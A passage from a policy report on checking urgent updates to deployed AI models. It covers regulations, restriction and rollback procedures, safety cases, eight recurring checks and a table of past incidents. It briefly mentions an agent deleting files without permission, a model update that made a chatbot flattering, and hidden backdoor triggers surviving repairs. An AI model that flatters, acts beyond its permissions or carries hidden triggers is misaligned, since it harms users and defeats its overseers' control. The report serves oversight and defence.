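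Whether the accord will affect emergency fixes depends on those standards. Audits of major launches alone would have missed the prompt edits at xAI and Anthropic. With access to a log of every change, an auditor could count how many changes skipped the normal checks and how many of the postponed checks the company later finished, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

A June 2026 executive order lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order is a poor fit for urgent releases because the review is voluntary, so a company in a hurry can skip it.

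| Rule | Which updates it covers | What the developer must do | Treatment of an emergency fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Those that materially weaken the case for safety | Assess before release, report up to 15 business days late | Covered if material, with no exemption |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "Substantially modified" versions, as the developer interprets this | Publish a report no later than release | Covered if substantial, with no exemption |
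| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Mainly those that add unexpected capability | Test for dangerous capabilities | Usually outside it |
| White House accord | Depends on the January standards | Hire an auditor and form a safety team | Undecided |

Businesses that use a vendor's model need their own rule for unannounced changes. *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, part of a standard from the software security organisation OWASP, requires a business to repeat its security evaluation after the model or version changes, before it continues any high-risk use. This covers the vendor updates that US bank guidance leaves out, but only if the business notices the change. The standard also requires the business to record which model version the vendor reports using.

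### Restricting a model while repairing it

None of these rules gives a developer much help with the first few hours. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a procedure for them, based on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They describe five ways to restrict a model already in use:

- block particular users or groups
- limit how often people can use it
- remove or filter some of its abilities
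- forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shut it down

All five remove something instead of adding something new, so most are less likely than a retrained model to have unknown side effects. They also give the developer time. If an agent has started deleting files without permission, the developer can remove its ability to delete files today and spend a week retraining the model.

Most of the procedure happens before anything goes wrong. The developer decides what will trigger a restriction and who can order it, and arranges alternatives for customers who depend on the model. It then monitors the model, restricts it if necessary, and afterwards repairs it and reviews what happened. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same approach, with preset thresholds and continuous logging.

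In one of their invented cases, a company makes a configuration change that lets customers send a model many more prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. People then use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while adding safeguards. The model never changes, so a company that tested only new models would have had no reason to run a test.

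O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can harm customers who rely on the model, damage the company's reputation and help its rivals. Restrictions are also largely unenforceable once people have downloaded a model's weights. The type of restriction matters too. xAI first limited who could make images with Grok, but removing the ability to edit photographs of real people would have addressed the harm more directly. O'Brien and colleagues argue carefully for their proposal from the practices of other industries, but they did not test it on an actual incident.

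### Using a safety case to decide what to retest

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The EU code requires something similar. The developer must justify each release and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In principle, this could make urgent updates much quicker to check, because the developer would only have to retest the parts of the argument that the update affects.

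Suppose a developer argues that its chatbot rarely helps with biological weapons because a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 95% of the rest. Only 0.05% of dangerous requests would then succeed. If the developer changes the classifier's threshold, it has to measure the classifier's block rate again but can keep the 95% figure for refusals. If it retrains the model, it has to measure the refusal rate again. If that rate fell to 50%, 0.5% of dangerous requests would succeed, ten times as many as before.

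It is hard to know which steps of a safety case an update affects. The classifier and the model may not be independent safeguards, since a request written to fool the classifier may also be more likely to fool the model. Retraining can also damage seemingly unrelated behaviour, as work on emergent misalignment showed. A safety case is therefore a good way to decide what to test first, but it is not enough to show that everything else is unaffected.

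### Eight checks that recur

Regulators, companies and researchers often recommend the same checks for different reasons. The following list combines eight checks, each supported by at least one of these groups. No group has proposed all eight together, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. A record of what changed. The operator writes down the old version, the new one, the reason and the person responsible. The EU code requires a changelog for each updated report. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, has drafted a requirement to document, test and approve every change to an AI model before deployment.
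2. A test that the fix works. The operator reproduces the original fault and repeats the same requests with the fix in place, in every product that has the fault. The FDA's change plans for medical devices include tests that a new version must pass, and EU signatories must check whether their safeguards work as planned.
3. A suite of past failures. The operator runs old faults and jailbreaks on both versions and reads the answers that got worse. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, and the research on negative flips supports the comparison answer by answer.
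4. Blocking tests for severe harms. These are a short, fixed set, and failing it stops the release. OpenAI's safety evaluations have this power, and the EU code forbids a release if the developer finds the risks unacceptable.
5. A hands-on session by someone who can stop the release. OpenAI promised to give more weight to such testing after the GPT-4o failure. US bank supervisors want reviewers to have enough standing to get a model changed, and the EU code encourages a senior role for risk that is separate from product development.
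6. Staged exposure with a stop rule. The operator decides in advance which results will halt the rollout. The EU code lists gradual access among its examples of safeguards, and Meta and Cloudflare have automated the decision to stop.
7. A rehearsed rollback. The operator keeps an earlier version ready, practises restoring it and tests it for the current fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing fallbacks for customers, and Cloudflare has held an emergency drill.
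8. A deadline for full evaluation. The 2011 US bank guidance recommended timelines for unfinished validation, and the consultancy CRA still does. Automatic expiry would make the deadline stronger.

The first seven items do not include outside evaluators, who belong in the full evaluation because they seldom have time to do useful work before an urgent release. The list also assumes that the operator has already built the tests, since writing a good test during an emergency is slow and easy to get wrong.

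### The checks applied to three invented updates

Suppose a chatbot has begun telling people they can safely stop taking prescribed medicines. The operator adds one line to the system prompt telling the model to leave such decisions to the prescriber. To test the fix, the operator repeats the reported conversations and several hundred variations. The most likely side effect is that the model becomes too cautious and will not say whether to take a common painkiller with food. The operator therefore replays 1,000 ordinary health questions with and without the new line. If 50 answers change noticeably and each takes three minutes to review, two people can finish in 75 minutes.

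The second update concerns a classifier that scores requests from 0 to 1 for biological danger and blocks anything above 0.8. Attackers have found wording that scores about 0.65, so the operator lowers the threshold to 0.6. The new setting blocks every request that the old one would block, so the tests for severe harm only need to confirm that it has reached every server, which is the kind of check that Knight Capital lacked.

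When an operator lowers a classifier's blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the main risk is blocking harmless users. If 0.05% of 100 million daily requests score between those values, the operator will block 50,000 more a day. It can count these requests from its logs in minutes without running the model, then read a sample to see how many were legitimate. If it were raising the threshold, perhaps because the classifier was blocking too many biology students, the main risk would be allowing dangerous requests, and it should run the full set of dangerous test requests.

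The third operator has an agent that deletes files without asking. The operator disables file deletion immediately, spends a week fine-tuning the model, and then wants to release the new weights and restore file deletion. This update needs the widest range of tests because fine-tuning can weaken unrelated safeguards. The operator should run the severe-harm tests with the classifiers both on and off, as SecureBio did.

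The hours below are rough estimates for a large operator whose automated tests already exist.

| Check | Prompt line | Lower classifier threshold | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Test of the fix | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Suite of past failures | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Tests for severe harms | 1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Hands-on session | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Rollback check | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
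| Staged exposure | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| Total hours | 11 | 6.5 | 96 |
| Hours if everything between the record and staging runs at once | 6.5 | 3.5 | 74 |
| Deadline for full evaluation | 2 weeks | 1 week | 20 business days |

An operator with enough staff could finish every check on the prompt line, except the full evaluation, in a working day, but some harms are too serious to allow that much time. In the first example, the operator could skip the staged exposure and release the new line to everyone after two and a half hours, because most users would otherwise keep receiving the dangerous advice for another four hours. The severe-harm tests and the hands-on session should be the last checks it drops, since they take at most two hours and are meant to catch the worst mistakes.

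Staging is more useful when the operator has a safe temporary restriction. The third operator has already disabled file deletion, so its users lose a convenience during the 74 hours but are not in danger. Even a four-hour stage covering one percent of a service with 100 million daily answers generates about 167,000 answers, although they reveal only faults that someone has set up a way to detect.

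Under the EU code, the prompt line and the lower threshold would probably not be material changes. Further training might be, and in that case 74 hours would rarely be enough. The developer would have to finish the full assessment before release, reusing whatever parts of the earlier one still applied, and the 20 business days for new evaluations would come before the release instead of after it.

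### Which past failures the checks would have caught

The next table matches the failures described earlier with the check most likely to have caught or limited each one.

| Failure | Most useful check | When it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's risk model, 2012 | A reviewer able to stop the release, then a deadline for the promised improvements | Before and after release |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A record compared with every server | Before release |
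| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged exposure | Early in the rollout |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Hands-on session by someone able to stop it | Before release |
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Test of the older version for flattery | Before the rollback |
| Grok, May 2025 | Record and approval that staff could not bypass | Before release |
| Grok, July 2025 | Record of the complete prompt the model received | Possibly before release |
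| GPT-5, August 2025 | Suite of past failures, if it had included conversations with people in distress | Before release |
| Cloudflare, November and December 2025 | Staged exposure | Early in the rollout |
| Grok's image limits, January 2026 | Test of the fix in both products | Before release |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Stop rule | During the rollout |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | None | |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Probably none | |
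| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | Full evaluation | After release |
| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 | Probably none | |

The checks match the failures in the table more closely than an operator should expect them to match future ones, because several come from promises that companies made after these same failures. Most of the releases were also not urgent. The table is therefore better evidence that the checks address real faults than that people would carry them out properly under time pressure.

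Tests for severe harms can be useful even though none appear in the table. When such a test finds a problem, the developer repairs the model before release and the public rarely hears about it. One exception is the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio discovered and published.

Some checks would have helped only if they had been stronger than the ones the companies already had. OpenAI had hands-on testers, xAI had a review process for prompts, and Knight released its code in stages, but none of these prevented the failures.

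The list would probably have missed three failures, which had different causes. No check can prevent a bad trade-off that a company makes knowingly, as Anthropic did on 4 March. The bug of 26 March appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and a two-hour hands-on session would have been very unlikely to include such a pause.

A stop rule would have caught ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins only if someone had thought to include harmless verbal habits in the rule, and an operator that applied such a rule would halt many releases over habits that did not matter. The hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found in repaired models are more dangerous because an emergency team unfamiliar with the original training data would have had little chance of writing a prompt that revealed them.
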